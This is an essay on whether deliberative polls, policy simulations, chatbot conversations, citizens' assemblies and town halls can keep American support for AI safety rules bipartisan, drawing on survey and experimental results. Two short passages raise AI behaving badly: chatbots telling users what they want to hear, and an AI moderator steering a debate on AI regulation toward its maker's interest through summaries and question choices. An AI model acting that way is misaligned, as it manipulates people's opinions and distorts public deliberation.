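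AI was also a topic at the Youth Vote, a 2024 deliberative poll that brought together 430 first-time voters. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024) reports that support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6 to 54.5 percent. The announcement doesn't break down this result by party, though it does so for several others, such as those on voting rights. Nathanael Fast of the University of Southern California, one of the organizers, said the students showed "a strong belief" that government should play a key role in AI safety. The result supports his claim only modestly, because support rose about 6 points to a bare majority and the question was about bias.

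Other technology proposals lost support over the same weekend. Fast and Liu report in *Youth and Technology* that support for requiring parental consent for social media users under 16 fell from 55 to 39 percent, partly because participants doubted that anyone could enforce it. Support for banning notifications to minors late at night or during school hours fell to 12 percent. Support for using AI to remove harmful content ended at 39 percent, and participants worried about overreach and bias. These voters were barely older than the people the rules would restrict, so an older sample might have been more supportive.

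The most recent American event was the NextGen Roundtable in July 2026, where 400 first-time voters discussed AI, immigration and other subjects over four days in Washington. The Hoover Institution, one of the hosts, has described participants' experiences but not how their opinions changed. In *About NextGen Roundtable*, the Close Up Foundation promised a follow-up survey and a report in the fall.

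### Assemblies in other countries

Organizers in other countries have mostly used citizens' assemblies. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals on AI in November 2025, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI* (2026) describes a Canadian youth assembly with 100 in-person participants in four cities over seven months. Both are useful examples of how to run a long discussion of AI, but neither can show what would happen between Republicans and Democrats.

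In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly that would represent all of humanity, be independent of governments and AI companies, and consider how fast advanced AI should be developed. As of September 2026 this was only a proposal. The assembly's independence could make its conclusions more trustworthy, but President Trump had just condemned a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he could easily describe a world assembly that way. An American event with Republican and Democratic sponsors would be less exposed to that attack.

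### Maryland's policymaking simulations

The clearest results by party come from a cheaper method, the policymaking simulation. Each respondent reads a briefing on a proposal, judges how convincing the arguments for and against it are, and makes a recommendation. Respondents do this alone, without discussion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran simulations on AI in 2024 and 2025. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the briefings and arguments.

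Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on the 2025 simulation, in which 1,202 respondents judged arguments for and against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including one that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing, so at least 36 percent must have found both arguments in any opposing pair convincing. Most people who recommended regulation had therefore not simply dismissed the case against it.

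The table shows the percentage in favor of each proposal, including results from a national survey the program conducted in February 2026. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Proposal | All, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before use, for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81 | 84 | 81 | 78 | 82 |
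| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77 | 82 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| Disclosure of how companies trained such AI | 72 | 77 | 76 | – | – |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or audio) | 83 | 83 | 81 | 89 | 88 |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 83 |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 81 | 75 | 77 | 81 | 82 |
| New federal agency for AI | – | – | – | 79 | 85 |
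| International treaty on large-scale AI | – | – | – | 78 | 82 |

At least 73 percent of each party supports every proposal in the table, and the parties differ by no more than 6 points on any of them. The 2024 simulation also found that majorities of both parties supported all seven proposals it covered (Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*). Its respondents were registered voters (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024), while the later surveys covered all adults, so small changes after 2024 may not reflect changes in opinion.

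The 2026 results for individual states and districts matter more to politicians than the national figures. In May and June, the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that support for a new AI agency ranged from 66 to 85 percent among Republicans and from 76 to 89 percent among Democrats. A Republican candidate in any of these places could have backed the agency without opposing most Republican voters there, at least when they were surveyed.

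But the program chose its 2026 questions because they had already won support from both parties, as it states in Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The paper counts 106 policies that majorities of both parties favored nationally, but that total can't show how often Republicans and Democrats agree, because the questions were selected for agreement. The surveys are better evidence that agreement on these proposals lasted.

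Republican support for audits fell by 9 points between 2025 and 2026, while Democratic support hardly changed. On both audits and testing, Republicans went from slightly more supportive than Democrats to slightly less. This could be an early sign of partisan sorting, since Trump signed his order against state AI laws in between. The shift could also come from a change of method. The program contrasts the 2026 surveys with its earlier "in-depth" ones and describes the 2026 surveys without mentioning any arguments. Republican support for labeling deepfakes rose by 6 points over the same period, so Republicans had not turned against AI rules in general.

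### What a simulation misses without discussion

A simulation can reach many more people than a deliberative poll, and respondents feel no pressure to agree with a group. But they can't question an expert or learn that a neighbor from the other party has the same worry. Information without discussion tends to change few minds, so a simulation probably leaves most opinions nearly unchanged.

The published results also give only each person's final recommendation. Without answers from before the briefing, or a comparison group that didn't read it, we can't tell whether the arguments brought Republicans and Democrats together. The parties were about equally familiar with the subject at the start. According to the Program for Public Consultation's published questionnaire (2025), 67 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats had read or heard at least some about concerns over AI, compared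 with 50 percent of independents.

Small choices in a briefing can matter more when participants have no chance to challenge them in discussion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that respondents read a comparison between testing AI in advance and the government's required testing of new drugs. Most people accept drug testing, so the comparison may have raised support. A comparison with ordinary business software, which companies release without government approval, would probably have lowered it. In a discussion group, someone might have raised that alternative.

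### Six chatbots and 65 proposals

A chatbot could provide some of the missing conversation without the cost of a weekend event. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether talking with a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll. They recruited 4,088 Americans from a paid survey site and used 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. About half came from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the rest concerned voting, climate and economic policy.

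The researchers randomly assigned each participant to chat with one of six language models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted about 10 minutes on average. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after the chatbot conversations with that in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This correlation was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the others. It did not appear in the control group, so using a chatbot can't by itself explain it. The six models had similar effects on opinion.

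But a chatbot and a deliberative poll can change the average opinion by the same amount and have very different effects on the gap between the parties. The table shows this with invented scores for equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Average | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After a group discussion | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| After a chatbot conversation | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

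The actual results resembled this example. The average party gap fell by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale in the deliberative polls, but did not change significantly after the chatbot conversations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the 0.31 figure combines AI proposals with proposals on other subjects, so the result can't show that discussion narrowed the gap on AI. It does suggest that a chatbot is a poor substitute for meeting people from the other party. One possible reason, according to Hewitt and colleagues, is that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear.

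The correlation also can't show that the chatbots' influence was good for people. Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as a fair standard because people can accept the process without agreeing on what the outcome should be. That argument depends on the briefings being balanced, and the researchers acknowledge that someone has to choose their contents. Chatbots and briefings may also both repeat the most common arguments in published writing. If those arguments lean one way, both the chatbots and the polls would lean that way too.

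### When AI moderates a debate about AI

An AI moderator has a conflict of interest in a discussion about AI because the company that built it may gain or lose from the outcome. If a group is discussing whether the government should test AI models before release, a moderator built by an affected company could influence the result through ordinary decisions, such as how it summarizes an objection or which questions it helps the group send to the experts. Nobody at the company would have to intend this, since training can give a model leanings its developers never chose.

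The risk depends on what the software does. A program that only gives everyone a turn to speak has less influence than a language model that rephrases arguments. In Meta's forum, the Stanford platform's moderator controlled the speaking queue, encouraged quiet participants to speak, and guided groups as they wrote their questions.

Participants' satisfaction is not a good test of whether an automated moderator is neutral. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews research in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one, including on whether the group considered opposing arguments. In another study, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to take a particular view. These results are encouraging, but people can't report an influence they didn't notice, and they may not notice when an argument is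 never raised.

Companies also influence discussions before they start. Malkin and Alnemr examine deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. For the 2023 forum on how chatbots should treat their users, Meta chose the countries and worked with Stanford. An outside committee checked the briefings, which protects against one-sided answers but not against a narrow set of questions. Participants who spend a weekend discussing a chatbot's personality don't tell us whether they think anyone should build a more powerful one.

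Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots moved people in an unusual direction on proposals about chatbots. However, their standard for those proposals was the Meta-sponsored forum, so any bias the forum and the chatbots shared would not show up. They recommend scrutinizing cases where a model moves opinion away from the deliberative result and toward its maker's financial interest. Using a competitor's model would not solve the problem, because all the leading companies have a stake in AI regulation and the six models affected opinion in similar ways.

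Organizers can avoid much of this by using human moderators, or software that only keeps time and calls on speakers, for discussions of AI safety. If they need a language model to keep costs down, they could randomly assign some groups to human moderators and compare how opinions change. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* raises a different objection, that automating too much of a deliberation can undermine its purpose, because people develop the skills democracy needs by taking part.

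### Agreement that was probably there before

None of these exercises has clearly narrowed a party gap on AI. The Maryland simulations found very small gaps, but ordinary polls of people who got no briefing also find small gaps on AI testing. So Republicans and Democrats probably agreed before they read the arguments.

An exercise on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements, supports this. In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill recruited more than 1,000 Americans, and the software sorted them into two groups by how they voted. The larger group (773 people) was very interested in regulating AI. The smaller group (273 people) was more optimistic about AI, somewhat more worried about government overreach, and more Republican. Yet both groups agreed that AI needs regulation to prevent misuse and protect privacy. The statements they agreed on were broad, so this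 is better evidence of a shared concern than of support for a particular law.

The agreement has survived some counterarguments. In September 2024 the AI Policy Institute polled 1,018 likely California voters, working with an economist who opposed the state's AI safety bill. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1 (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). Respondents to the Maryland simulation also supported testing after reading that it could slow innovation. But that warning is vague. Respondents would face a harder question if they were told how much a testing agency would spend, or how many months a useful product might be delayed.

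Enforcement may be a bigger threat to agreement. The Youth Vote participants acknowledged that social media can harm young people's mental health, but turned against specific restrictions after discussing how these would work. Support for an AI testing rule could fall in the same way if participants learned that experts disagree about which tests can detect a dangerous model. This wouldn't necessarily divide the parties, since both could lose confidence in the rule.

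The 2025 Maryland question about autonomous weapons came closest to testing how concern about competition with other countries affects support for limits on AI. Majorities found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Even so, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats supported the treaty. That is encouraging, but a treaty is supposed to bind rivals too, while Trump and Speaker Johnson object to slowing down while China continues. None of these exercises seems to have had Republicans and Democrats deliberate about whether to do that.

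The surveys also left out alternatives that Republican leaders favor. At a December 2025 symposium that the Stanford lab helped organize, Representative Jay Obernolte said that existing regulators, rather than a central authority, should oversee AI in their own sectors, according to the Hoover Institution. Two months later, 79 percent of Republicans told the Maryland researchers that they favored a new federal agency for AI. They were choosing between that agency and no agency, and some might have preferred Obernolte's plan if they had heard it.

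## How long the effects last and whether they reach voters and lawmakers

The next presidential election is in November 2028, almost two years away. A discussion held this winter would protect agreement on AI safety only if its effects lasted through that campaign and reached people who had not taken part. Researchers have followed up with participants in the America in One Room polls of 2019, 2021 and 2023, and in the 2024 Youth Vote. How much of the effect remained depended on the subject, and probably on how long the researchers had waited.

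### Ten months after Dallas

By July 2020, ten months after the weekend in Dallas, participants' policy views had largely returned to where they started. Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Conservatives' scores had generally fallen over the weekend and liberals' had risen, but by July both had moved much of the way back. The small remaining differences from the starting scores "appear to wash out" in a comparison with the control group.

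*The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford center that Fishkin's lab belongs to, instead describes the remaining change as small but still significant compared with the control group. The article is the better source because the summary only condenses it, but by either account little change remained.

Warmer feelings toward the other party also faded. Norman Bradburn, one of the researchers, told the journal Democracy that participants' improved views of their opponents had lasted. But the article reports that thermometer ratings reverted much as policy views did, and suggests that the 2020 campaign revived the hostility.

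Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading doesn't undermine a deliberative poll as public consultation. The poll is meant to find out what people think when they have just weighed the arguments, and officials can act on that even if participants later change their minds. This is a fair defense of the method, but whether an issue becomes partisan depends on what voters believe months later, when party leaders are telling them what to think.

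### Three months after the 2023 poll

More of the change lasted after the 2023 poll on election rules. The Stanford lab's follow-up, *America in One Room*, surveyed participants and controls again about three months later. Republican support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions rose from 35 to 57 percent over the weekend, then fell to 48 percent by the follow-up. Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 percent, then fell to 38. The largest lasting change it reports was in Republican opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls, which rose from 31 to 63 percent, then fell to 59.

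However, lasting changes in opinion did not always bring the parties closer together. The table shows the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who agreed with each of six items before the discussions and three months afterward.

| Item | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 73 → 77 | 43 → 55 | 30 → 22 points |
| Make each state's chief election official a nonpartisan professional | 49 → 50 | 52 → 60 | 3 → 10 points |
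| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 72 → 81 | 80 → 93 | 8 → 12 points |
| Keep electing representatives from single-member districts | 60 → 53 | 37 → 27 | 23 → 26 points |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 32 → 38 | 57 → 62 | 25 → 24 points |
| Ranked-choice voting better reflects the public's views | 33 → 39 | 57 → 60 | 24 → 21 points |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats narrowed on three items and widened on three. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, and they aren't evidence that the parties generally moved closer. On several items, both parties moved in the same direction and stayed about as far apart as before.

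The follow-up also reports only the changes in policy views that were still significant relative to the control group. These results are good evidence that some changes last, but they give little indication of how often, since the original poll covered 76 proposals.

The most obvious reason for the difference between the two polls is time. The Dallas participants were surveyed after ten months and the later group after three, and nobody surveyed either group at the other interval. The 2020 presidential campaign probably mattered too, because it exposed the Dallas participants to months of party messages about immigration and health care. There is some evidence that opinion changes can survive a campaign. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, surveyed participants in the July 2024 Youth Vote before and after that year's election and found "some persistent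 opinion changes." For example, participants still preferred education to regulation for dealing with young people's use of social media. But these were first-time voters, whose party loyalties may have been weaker.

The subjects also differed. Few people arrive with firm convictions about ballot audits or ranked-choice voting, and party leaders seldom campaign on them, so participants are less likely to return to their old views. In this respect, government testing of AI models is still closer to ballot audits than to immigration. That may change by the fall of 2028, and the results from Dallas would then be the better guide.

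### Different votes a year later

The largest lasting difference between the Dallas participants and the control group was in how they planned to vote. Shortly before the 2020 election, a year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points among controls. If everyone had chosen one of the two, Biden's share would have been about 64 percent among participants and 52 percent among controls.

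Fishkin and colleagues call their explanation a "civic awakening." Compared with controls, participants later followed the campaign more closely, and they were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing and to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. That knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, but it had ten months later, which suggests that participants were learning about politics on their own. The changes were largest among people whose scores put them slightly left of center, many of whom had paid little attention to politics. By this explanation, deliberation made them more likely to vote according to their policy views, which were closer to Biden's.

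The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Participants and controls did not become less alike as people dropped out of the surveys. Participants and controls who started with similar views also rated the government's response to COVID-19 similarly, so the pandemic probably did not affect the two groups' votes differently. The main results held when the researchers used official records to check who had voted.

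But the engagement account explains only a small part of the roughly 12-point difference in Biden's share between the two groups. The researchers tested it with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the pre-election survey, paying attention to the campaign, feeling worth listening to and knowing more about politics made people more likely to plan to vote, but did not significantly affect support for Biden. The shift in policy views over the weekend did, raising the chance of supporting him by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 among people slightly left of center.

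The researchers treat that policy shift as a sign of how deeply people deliberated. It could equally reflect persuasion, since people who moved left over a weekend might well vote for the more liberal candidate. But that explanation is also odd, because their policy views had mostly moved back by July.

Part of the gap in voting may have existed before anyone went to Dallas. The researchers built a statistical model that predicted the controls' voting plans from their answers a year earlier, including their opinions of Trump and Biden. When applied to participants, the model was about right for most of them and wrong mainly for people slightly left of center. The weekend could therefore explain the whole gap only if it had an enormous effect on that group. The researchers also did not randomly choose who deliberated and who served as a control. The political scientists Michael Neblo, Kevin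 Esterling and David Lazer raised problems of selection and dropout in a 2019 exchange with Fishkin in *Critical Dialogue*, arguing that his conclusions need stronger evidence on this point.

Fishkin and colleagues say their result has no partisan meaning, because deliberation might help the other side in another election. A Republican senator deciding whether to sponsor a national discussion of AI would find that hard to accept. The best-known event of this kind was followed by a much larger lead for the Democratic candidate, although nobody has shown that the event caused most of it.

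### Climate as a reason to choose a party

The follow-up to the 2021 climate poll raises a more direct problem for AI safety. In October 2022, researchers asked participants and controls how important climate change was to their vote and whether they wanted Democrats to control Congress. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by much the same team, reports that among people who gave climate the highest importance, participants were about 10 percent more likely than similar controls to want Democratic control. Among those who considered climate unimportant, participants were 23 percent less likely. In the control group, the importance people gave to climate hardly predicted which party they preferred.

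The researchers describe this as deliberative voting, in which people connect their views on an issue to their choice of party. It also looks a lot like partisan sorting. The weekend brought the two parties' supporters closer on climate policy, but it may also have made people's climate views a better predictor of which party they wanted in power.

The effect seems specific to the subject of the discussion, because the importance people gave to crime or democracy predicted their preferences equally well in both groups. But the researchers measured the importance people gave to climate a year after the event, so participants and controls who gave the same answer may not have been alike. A participant who still thought climate unimportant after spending a weekend on it was probably a firm skeptic, while a control who gave that answer might never have thought about it. The researchers adjusted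 for party and earlier views on climate, but this only partly corrects for the problem. In their mediation analysis, increases in climate worry, belief and knowledge made climate more important to people's votes on five of six measures, but affected their preference for Congress on only three.

It is also unclear how well participants' changes in policy opinion lasted. Stanford's *America in One Room Climate and Energy* reports that when someone asked the organizers whether participants returned to their old opinions, the answer was that they do "to some degree."

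Deliberation could make AI safety more partisan if it persuades people that the issue matters while only one party promises to act on it. If the Republican nominee in 2028 opposed AI testing, a Republican who left a discussion determined to vote for it would have to choose between voting for the Democrat and giving up on testing. Either choice would tie the issue more closely to party. A Republican primary with candidates for and against testing would let that voter act on the issue without changing parties. Organizers who want to keep the issue from becoming more partisan should therefore hold deliberations in the months before the primaries and ask candidates in both parties for their positions.

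### If 1 percent of voters took part

Even if the effects on participants last, too few people take part to change national opinion. Suppose 1 percent of each party's voters join a discussion, and the gap between the parties on an AI proposal shrinks among them by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, similar to the larger changes in Dallas. If half of that reduction lasts and nobody else changes their mind, the national party gap falls by 0.01 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.0075 points.

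A poll of 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats would not reliably detect a change that small. If answers have a standard deviation of 3, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 0.26 points, which is 35 times as much. Even this scenario is ambitious. More than 150 million Americans vote in a presidential election, so one percent of them would be over 1.5 million people, nearly 3,000 times as many as went to Dallas.

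If each participant talked with two other people afterward and shifted their views half as much as the participant's own had shifted, the total effect would double, but only to 0.015 points. Without those conversations, two-thirds of all voters would have to take part to narrow the national gap by half a point.

### Deliberation Day and automated moderators

In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed something on that scale, a national holiday called "Deliberation Day" two weeks before major elections. According to Democracy, voters would watch a debate between the candidates, meet in groups of 15 to think of questions, and then put those questions to local representatives of each side in assemblies of 500. Fishkin and Ackerman called the idea "realistic utopianism," and Congress has shown no sign of adopting it.

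Even if Congress established Deliberation Day, it would be a poor way to keep an issue from becoming partisan. It would come at the end of a campaign and begin with the two candidates speaking, so voters would learn the parties' positions before discussing anything. They might be better informed about the candidates, but they would also have received strong party cues.

Stanford's automated moderator is a more practical way to increase the number of participants. The software limits each turn to 45 seconds and intervenes when someone is abusive. It also has the group decide some matters, such as whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal. In one group at the 2023 event, the software flagged the language of a man who appeared to be drunk and asked the others whether to remove him, and they voted to let him stay.

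The software can run many groups at once, so the number of moderators no longer limits the size of an event. Finding people willing to spend the time is harder. To recruit the nearly 600 participants for the 2023 poll, NORC contacted 30,000 people, and only about 40 percent said they would consider taking part. Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford lab, told Democracy that her attempts to sign up adults for wider discussions had stalled because so few accepted. Larry Diamond, another Stanford researcher, suggests working through Rotary Clubs and churches, with a national clearinghouse supplying balanced briefings. That would reach people through groups they already trust, but the participants would be less representative.

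Governments would also struggle to manage such a system. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that the tools for discussions with tens of thousands of people already exist, but that public bodies lack the staff to evaluate them and often don't use their right to audit them. Such software also has no established certification.

### Reaching voters who hear only the result

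Publicity could have a larger effect than participation because it reaches many more people. If a third of voters heard the result of a discussion, and the gap among them shrank by 0.1 points, the national gap would fall by about 0.033 points. That is more than four times the effect if 1 percent of voters took part, but still far too small to notice.

It is uncertain whether publicity has even that effect. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies of how minipublics affect people who did not attend and, in the long term, those who did. They concluded that the evidence for most of these effects was still tentative. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* warns that on highly polarized issues, hearing about other people's deliberation may do little and sometimes backfires.

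A recent vote in Fort Collins, Colorado, is more encouraging. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, reports that after years of dispute over the site of a demolished stadium, the city council asked 20 randomly selected residents what to do with it. After 30 hours of work, they recommended a mix of recreation, restored habitat and cultural space. When a group campaigning for a single use put its plan on the ballot, the council added the residents' plan, which won 67 percent support to the other plan's 45 percent. Lukensmeyer, who has spent decades promoting public deliberation, takes this as evidence that voters trusted the process, but they may just have preferred a plan with something for everyone. The dispute also was not between Republicans and Democrats.

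### Ireland, and governments that commit in advance

Ireland is the usual example of deliberation that changed a country's laws. In 2012 its government set up a convention of 100 people, about two-thirds of them randomly chosen citizens and the rest politicians. After 79 percent of the convention's members endorsed same-sex marriage, the government came under pressure to hold a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2015. A later assembly recommended legalizing abortion, which voters approved in 2018.

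The assemblies clearly helped put both questions on the ballot. Their effect on public opinion is harder to establish. Irish views on both subjects had been growing more liberal for years, so voters might have approved the changes anyway. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) distinguishes a policy that matches what a minipublic wanted from one that officials adopted after considering its advice. Likewise, a referendum result that matches an assembly's recommendation doesn't prove that the assembly persuaded the voters.

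Ireland also had two advantages that the United States lacks. Its major parties did not oppose each other on same-sex marriage, and its constitution lets voters settle such questions in a national referendum. An American assembly on AI could only advise Congress or try to get a measure on the ballot in some states. The 2012 convention's mixed membership, which gave politicians a stake in the result, would be the easiest part of the Irish model to transfer.

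A minipublic has more influence when those in power agree beforehand to act on its conclusions. In 2017, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, let a deliberative poll decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. He had campaigned against nuclear power but promised to accept the outcome. The participants voted to complete the reactors and to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power over time, and Moon kept his promise. In France, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens for ways to cut carbon emissions, then ignored their most far-reaching proposals. The participants rated the government's response 3 out of 10.

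The United States has tried deliberation about national policy without such a commitment. In 2010, more than 3,400 people in 19 cities discussed the national debt, and Lukensmeyer reports that they agreed on a combination of spending cuts and higher revenue. Congress did not reach an agreement of its own. In Texas, by contrast, the sponsors had the authority to act on the results. Electric utilities commissioned eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 to help them plan the state's power supply. Participants strongly favored more wind power, and a later study found that what the utilities heard increased their interest in renewable energy.

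### When lawmakers take part

If ordinary voters can't easily pass on what they learn, organizers could bring in lawmakers. *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion* (Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues, 2015) reports on online town halls that connected members of Congress with samples of their constituents. Twelve House members, five Republicans and seven Democrats, held 19 sessions on immigration in 2006, with about 20 constituents in each. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, held a session for 175 people on the treatment of terrorism detainees in 2008.

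Constituents typed questions and the member answered by voice for 35 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to read background material and attend a session, or to read the material only. This design is stronger than the one in Dallas because both groups had said they were willing to take part.

Compared with people who only read, those who attended the House sessions moved toward their member's position on a path to citizenship by 14 percent of the scale's length. They hardly moved on the number of legal immigrants, which the sessions barely covered, so they were responding to the discussion rather than adopting all of their member's views. Attendance also increased trust in the member and raised the share who planned to vote for that member by 13.8 percentage points. When people reported their votes after the November election, the effect was 9.8 points, which could have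 been due to chance. The changes were not limited to constituents from the member's own party.

This makes town halls useful but risky for AI safety. A Republican representative who supports testing could persuade both Republicans and Democrats in the district to support it, but one who opposes testing could turn both against it. If most Republican members opposed testing and most Democratic members supported it, town halls across the country would probably widen the party gap, because Republican voters are more likely than Democratic voters to live in districts with Republican representatives.

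Fishkin asked Neblo, Esterling and Lazer, who designed the town halls, whether they had measured deliberation or one-sided persuasion. The members had most of the expertise and mainly defended their own positions, and 35 minutes is short for weighing arguments. The three replied that constituents controlled the agenda through their questions, and that even in Levin's large session most people got an answer to a question close to their own. Organizers could meet Fishkin's objection by having two members with opposing views answer questions together.

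The experiment measured effects on constituents, so it can't show whether members changed their minds or their votes. It also reached few people, and even a member who held a session for 175 new constituents every week for a year would reach only 9,100, or about 1.2 percent of the residents of an average House district.

From September to December 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and a group that included the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed forums on AI with technology executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. Their roadmap, published in May 2024, called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. It left most questions of regulation to Senate committees, and Congress has not passed a broad AI law since.

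The House task force that produced joint recommendations in December 2024 had equal numbers from each party. Five months later, House Republicans passed the tax bill containing the ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no Democratic votes. The task force may have helped members understand the subject and one another, and its chairman, Jay Obernolte, was still looking for a compromise with a Democrat in 2026. But its general recommendations did not commit anyone to a position on preempting state laws, the question that divided them.

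Nobody surveyed members before and after these discussions, so there is no way to know how much the discussions changed their views. In a better test, researchers would randomly invite half of the interested members of Congress to a weekend on a specific testing bill, with experts on both sides. They could then use public records to compare how many members from each half cosponsored the bill. With so few members, the test could detect only a large effect.

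### Whether members are free to act

A Republican member of Congress who came out of such a weekend in favor of federal testing would still have to win the next primary. Most House districts are safe for one party, so the primary is often the only election a member is likely to lose, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election. Most Republican voters support testing in polls, but they seldom choose a candidate because of it, so a member has more to fear from an opponent with Trump's endorsement or an AI industry group's money. Democrats face some of the same pressure, as the industry's spending against Alex Bores showed.

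Town halls might give members a little more freedom. Minozzi and colleagues suggest that constituents interpret ambiguous events in favor of politicians they trust, which gives those politicians more latitude. A member who explained a vote for AI testing to constituents beforehand might withstand criticism of it more easily. The researchers did not test this, and they recruited constituents in general rather than primary voters.

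Party leaders are a separate obstacle because they largely decide which bills reach a vote, as the intimate images bill showed in 2024. Lukensmeyer proposes that when Congress formally requests a citizens' assembly, the assembly's recommendations should go directly to the floor of both chambers. This would force members to take a public position, but leaders would first have to support a rule that weakened their own control. Lukensmeyer acknowledges that it is unclear why members would want to share that power.

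House members can already get around their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill if 218 of them sign it. Republicans and Democrats did this in November 2025 to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Such petitions seldom succeed because signing one openly defies the leadership. A Republican who signed one for an AI safety bill would probably be defying Trump as well.
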